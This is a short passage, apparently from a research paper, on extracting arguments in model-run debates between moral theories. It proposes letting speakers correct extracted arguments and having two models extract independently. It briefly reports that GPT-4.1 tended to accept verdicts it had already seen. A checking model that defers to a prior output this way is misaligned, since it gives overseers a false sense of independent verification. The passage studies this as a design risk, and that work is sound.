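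CHAL avoids part of this problem by having the debaters write their positions in a structured form from the start. This works for models, but Atkinson and colleagues found with their dialogue game that it is a burden for people. For people, Mirsky and colleagues recommend an interface that links each extracted argument to its evidence and lets users correct the premises and attacks. In a debate between moral theories, each side should be able to correct the extracted version of its argument before the solver runs.

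A second model could also check the extraction. But if it sees the first model's version before producing its own, it may accept that version, as GPT-4.1 tended to accept verdicts it had already seen. It would be safer to have the two models extract the arguments separately and then ask the speakers about any differences.
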